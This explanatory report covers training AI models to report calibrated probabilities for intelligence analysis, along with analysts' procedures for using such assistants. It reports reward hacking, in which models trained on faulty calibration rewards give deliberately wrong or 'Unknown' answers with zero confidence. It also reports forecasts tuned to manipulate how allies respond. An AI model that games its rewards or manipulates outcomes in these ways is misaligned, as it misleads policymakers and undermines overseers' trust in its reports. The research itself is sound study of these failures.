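Developers can change what an assistant's training rewards, and agencies can change how analysts work with the assistant. Experiments support several changes to training, although nearly all the experiments used small models and questions with settled answers. Most of the working procedures proposed for intelligence agencies have no published trials.

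### Rules that reward an honest number

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose an assistant's true belief is that State A has a 70 percent chance of invading. If it states a probability q, its expected Brier loss is

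> 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only when q is 0.7. The logarithmic rule is also proper. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred.

| Stated probability of invasion | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Right-or-wrong grading: average points for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
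| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.2725 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.70 |

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for the honest number, because "yes" earns the same points whatever probability comes with it.

Even under the Brier score, the 95 percent forecast scores better than the honest 70 percent forecast whenever State A invades, which happens seven times in ten. It scores worse on average because its penalty in the other three cases is so large. Training therefore needs many questions, since a handful of past crises could easily teach a model to overstate its confidence.

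### RLCR

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) adds the Brier score to right-or-wrong grading. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, discuss what it might have got wrong, and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

> reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns most by stating q = p, and its average reward is then p². In the border example, "yes, 70 percent" earns 0.49 on average and "no, 30 percent" earns 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the model does better by picking the likelier answer.

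The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. In a third of cases they had removed one of the two needed paragraphs, and in another third they had removed both, so the model had to notice when it lacked the evidence. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and then calibration error in points.

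| Test | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 53 | 63.0%, 37 | 62.1%, 3 |
| Six other tests, same model | 53.3%, 40 | 53.9%, 46 | 56.2%, 21 |
| Mathematics | 56.1%, 39 | 72.9%, 26 | 72.7%, 10 |
| Five other tests, same model | 47.8%, 45 | 52.5%, 49 | 50.9%, 25 |

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, which comes from the researchers' own university, reports that the method cut calibration error by up to 90 percent without reducing accuracy. The 90 percent figure matches the HotpotQA results. On unfamiliar tests, the error was still about half that of right-or-wrong training, and the mathematics model lost 1.6 points of accuracy. The remaining average error of 21 points is nearly as wide as ICD 203's whole band for "likely".

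The trained model also remained somewhat overconfident on unfamiliar material. When the researchers collected its different answers to one question, its confidence in them could add up to more than 100 percent. An assistant with this fault might assign a 70 percent probability to invasion and 50 percent to the coercive exercise.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retested RLCR with other models. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy on mathematics by less than a point and reduced calibration error from 32 points to 16. With a Llama-based model, accuracy was 52.1 percent under RLCR and 59.5 percent under right-or-wrong training. Whether RLCR improves calibration with little loss of accuracy therefore depends on the model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes such losses to a conflict between accuracy and calibration during training, and proposes rewarding the reasoning and the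 confidence statement separately.

In Lee and Lee's own method, the model states a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two numbers differ. When the answer is wrong, the model loses more reward the more confident it was in its reasoning. On unfamiliar tests, this reduced the Llama-based model's calibration error to 19 points, from 28 under RLCR. Because training ties the second number to whether the answer was right, it carries no separate information about the sources, although it may look like analytic confidence.

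### "Rewarding Doubt"

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic scoring rule and treated confidence as a bet. The model first answers a trivia question, then rates its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Only the confidence rating affects its training. Because the answer is already fixed, the model cannot improve its score by changing it.

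The calibration error of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 34.6 points to 2.3, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. Its score for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones rose from 59 to 86 percent, where chance is 50. In the same comparison, the reward-model corrections proposed by Leng and colleagues changed the calibration error only slightly.

The benefits of training on trivia carried over unevenly to other kinds of questions. On medical exam questions, the trained model's error fell from 44.8 points to 11.5. On common-sense questions, it rose slightly, from 28.2 to 29.3, although the model's confidence became a somewhat better guide to which answers were right. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants that agencies are buying.

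### Paying a model to be wrong

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, their model learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to zero. Adding points for correct answers is meant to prevent this, but the points have to outweigh the improvement in Brier score that the model gets from deliberately wrong answers.

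*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault "confidence reward hacking". The table compares five schemes. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0 under all of them, so a negative figure means that giving up scores higher than an honest attempt. The last column gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 after training on HotpotQA questions with some source paragraphs removed.

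| Reward | Honest answer, 70% likely to be right | Honest answer, 40% likely to be right | Accuracy on easy / medium / hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 62.7% / 42.5% / 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.49 | 0.16 | 63.2% / 41.8% / 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 0.28 | −0.08 | 53.0% / 23.2% / 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 0.09 | −0.27 | 20.2% / 6.2% / 2.0% |
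| Brier only | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The double Brier scheme would cause no trouble on a yes-or-no question, such as whether State A will invade, because the better answer always has at least an even chance of being right. It could cause trouble on a question such as where State A will cross the border, because even the best guess might have only a 40 percent chance. Toward the end of training, models under the faulty schemes sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

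Some of those replies may have been reasonable, since the missing paragraphs made some questions impossible to answer from the text. But the model also became less accurate on easy questions that it could otherwise get right. An analyst who did this would breach ICD 203's rule against avoiding difficult judgments.

The fault is easy to miss. On the original HotpotQA questions, with nothing removed, the same logarithmic scheme lowered accuracy by only about one point. A developer who looked only at calibration could mistake the failure for success. In a guessing game that Damani and colleagues devised, the logarithmic scheme produced a calibration error of zero without a single right answer. Tan and colleagues found that giving the logarithmic term less weight prevented the problem in their tests, and that this should also be safe in theory if there is a limit on how close a stated confidence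 can get to 0 or 100 percent.

Their results also show that developers have some choice about which way a model errs. Two proper scoring rules can both make 70 percent the best report, while one penalizes a report of 80 percent more than 60 and the other does the reverse. Models trained under rules that penalized overconfidence more heavily were generally less overconfident.

### Why some developers penalize hedges

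Vague wording is another way to escape a low score. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, which trains models to describe images, a judging model compares each description with the picture. If the description says an awning "might be red or orange", the judge has trouble marking it wrong. The developers therefore told the judge to count a hedge as an error when the picture is clear, and they also set an automatic limit on words such as "possibly".

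They also found that models could avoid errors by saying less. When the judge gave each description a single overall score, the descriptions quickly became shorter, with fewer false claims but more of the picture left out. Nobody can mark a missing sentence as false, so an assistant trained to avoid errors in intelligence drafts might likewise omit the coercive exercise.

The judge's instruction would suit intelligence work better than the other penalty, because a reviewer can use the three border reports to decide whether "might" reflects a real gap in the evidence. The reviewer has to have seen the reports to apply the instruction.

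Asking a model for a numerical probability removes most of the need to check its wording, provided that the scoring penalizes a refusal to give one. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two ways of scoring a forecast with no usable probability. One assigns the maximum Brier loss of 1. The other assigns 0.25, so a model that gives no probability scores the same as one that forecasts 50 percent.

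Developers can also calibrate expressions of uncertainty directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a phrase as a distribution of probabilities, since different readers interpret it differently, and reports better calibration than methods that rely on prompts. A simpler option for ICD 203, once an assistant has a well-calibrated probability, is for software to look up the corresponding term and print both.

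### Training on real events

A program can check answers to trivia and mathematics questions immediately. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the logarithmic scoring rule to news events, whose outcomes are known only later. They cut off a collection of news articles at a past date, had a model write questions about what would happen next, and used later articles to determine the answers. The model being trained, Qwen3-32B, saw only the earlier articles.

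After training on 5,120 such questions, the model answered 293 others written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50 percent, to 0.179. Its calibration error fell from 21.8 points to 10.4. This result is the most relevant to intelligence work because the model had to judge uncertain political and economic events, and the gains extended to questions from a different source.

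In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a small model search for its own evidence while training on more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its final score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about a twentieth of the running cost, but the gap is too small to rank the two models on only 265 test questions. Neither model was much use on this set, since both scores are about what someone would get by answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question.

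*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that after enough passes through the same questions, models can drift toward forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. A likely reason is that once a model has effectively memorized how a particular crisis ended, certainty about that crisis earns the best score, even under a proper scoring rule. Afifi and colleagues made only one pass through their questions.

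### What does not carry over to intelligence

Intelligence questions often resolve late or never. The events in Turtel and colleagues' training set resolved within days or weeks, and they discarded any question whose outcome they could not establish with high confidence. Perhaps nobody will ever learn whether State A's president decided to invade and then reversed the decision, so a training set built this way would leave that question out. It would contain many questions about elections and court rulings, which look quite different from judgments about secret intentions.

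An agency could build its own set from old reports with known outcomes, as long as it hid everything dated after each forecast. It might not have enough forecasts, though. The Canadian unit's archive, one of the best of its kind, yielded 2,013 forecasts that researchers could score, fewer than half as many as Turtel and colleagues used.

A warning can also change the event it describes. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that this cannot happen, and McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. For example, an assistant's forecast above 60 percent could lead allies to send reinforcements, which would reduce the true chance of invasion from 70 to 30 percent.

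| Stated probability | Allies' response | True chance of invasion | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Send reinforcements | 30% | 0.37 |
| 60% | Do nothing | 70% | 0.22 |
| 30% | Do nothing | 70% | 0.37 |

No forecast here stays accurate once the allies react to it. The assistant scores best by saying 60 percent, which is just low enough to keep the allies at home, and this makes the invasion more than twice as likely as it would have been after the warning. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructed rules that avoid it in a simplified model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proved that if a forecast has only limited influence on a yes-or-no event, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring forecast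 close to one that stays accurate after people react. It also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

A model trained on settled events has no direct opportunity to learn to influence outcomes, but it would still learn from a distorted record. If a good warning led governments to deter an attack, the record shows a warning and no attack, and training would teach the model to give lower probabilities in similar cases. One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, such as a 70 percent chance of attack without reinforcements and a 30 percent chance with them. Policymakers would also find the pair more useful than a single forecast, though only one of the two can be checked against events.

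Finally, none of these rewards depends on how an assistant describes its sources. Training on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs taught a model to lower its stated confidence when it had less evidence. That is useful, but a policymaker also needs to know what evidence is missing, and a developer would have to reward the assistant separately for saying so.

### Procedures with measured effects

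An agency that cannot retrain an assistant can still give it better instructions. Damani and colleagues ran the closest published test of a tradecraft checklist. Their longer prompt told the model to list specific points where it could be wrong, avoid generic statements, and mention other approaches that might lead to a different answer. They gave this prompt to a model with ordinary right-or-wrong training and tested the RLCR model without it.

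| Model | Calibration error, HotpotQA (points) | Six other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong training | 37 | 46 |
| Right-or-wrong training, with the prompt | 34 | 39 |
| RLCR, without the prompt | 9 | 26 |
| RLCR, with the prompt | 3 | 21 |

The prompt helped both models, but most of the improvement came from the reward. A model not trained to be calibrated can fill in a section on its own uncertainty and remain almost as overconfident as before. Nobody has published the same comparison for the leading assistants, which may gain more from such instructions than small models with ordinary training do.

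Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a different instruction on four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They told each model how it would be scored on 4,326 short factual questions, for instance that declining to answer would earn 75 percent of the credit for a right answer. The models declined more often as that credit rose, but at 75 and 90 percent, all four would still have scored higher by declining every question. At 75 percent, this means fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right.

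Stating the stakes therefore improved these models' behavior, but not enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a model to follow such instructions more closely. In forecasting, though, a probability is more useful than a refusal to answer. Under a 75 percent threshold, an assistant that is 70 percent confident in a forecast about State A should decline to answer, and the policymaker would lose a useful warning.

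Kalai and colleagues also tested a second pass, in which each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers. When the instructions stated a penalty for errors, the second pass improved the overall score at every penalty level. Like other consistency checks, it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

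Asking one model the same question repeatedly works less well for forecasts. Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B. On the Metaculus questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.239, but calibration error got slightly worse. On their news questions, both measures got worse.

### Separate passes and dissenting models

Several plausible procedures have not been tested directly. In one, the assistant would first list each border report with its date, origin and content, without drawing conclusions. An analyst would check the list against the originals, and the assistant would then estimate the probability from the checked list in a second pass. This would keep a forceful conclusion from influencing the choice of evidence. It would also give the analyst a chance to notice the shared source.

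The second pass should probably take place in a new conversation, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. Without the human check, splitting the work between passes might do harm. If the first pass misread a ship's manifest, the second would base its assessment on the wrong cargo, however careful its reasoning.

Another common suggestion is to have a different company's model argue against the draft. An assistant told to disagree will usually produce an objection, so an objection alone is little evidence of a problem with the draft. To test the procedure, an agency could run it on old assessments, some right and some wrong, and count how often the second model identified the actual weakness in each group. If it objected just as strongly to the sound assessments, analysts would soon learn to ignore it. In HypoArena, structured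 techniques helped on some kinds of case and hurt on others.

### Labels, records and checklists

In the Chinese ship case, officials seem not to have realized at first that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Disclosure proposals address this problem for readers. An essay in The Cipher Brief proposes extending the tradecraft standards to cover the data that went into an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a particular model. It also suggests building the standards into the tools. Other practitioners want intelligence products to show which parts an assistant contributed.

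No published experiment measures whether such labels improve decisions. Their wording probably matters a great deal. If nearly every product carries "prepared with AI assistance", readers will learn as little from it as from "moderate confidence". A commander who read "a chatbot identified this cargo, and no analyst has read the manifest" would know what to ask next. Someone might also read the manifest before publication to avoid the embarrassment of printing that label.

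The practical case for keeping records of prompts is stronger, even without a trial. To rerun a query like the one about the ship's cargo, investigators would need the prompt, the model version, the retrieved documents and the first reply, because vendors replace models and databases change. These records help after an error, but they prevent one only if a reviewer reads them before the product goes out.

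Each of these procedures can produce the form of good tradecraft without its substance. The Cipher Brief's essay warns that tradecraft may become a "performative" exercise, and the RLCR experiments provide a small example. On mathematics problems, training improved the model's confidence scores, but its written discussions of uncertainty, which would have passed a checklist review, stayed generic and were often unrelated to the steps of the solution.

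An agency can test whether a checklist makes an assistant's warnings depend on the evidence. It could give the assistant two versions of the border file, one in which two of the three reports share a source and one in which all three are independent, and ask for a draft that follows ICD 203 each time. If the checklist worked, only the first draft would warn about the overlap, and the second would give a higher probability or firmer analytic confidence. If both drafts contained the same warning, the assistant would have copied a phrase that good assessments tend to include.

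The same precaution applies to forms that analysts fill in. If the software fills in the sourcing section automatically, it no longer shows that anyone has looked at the sources. The agency could leave one field for the analyst, asking for a detail that is in the original report but not in the assistant's summary.
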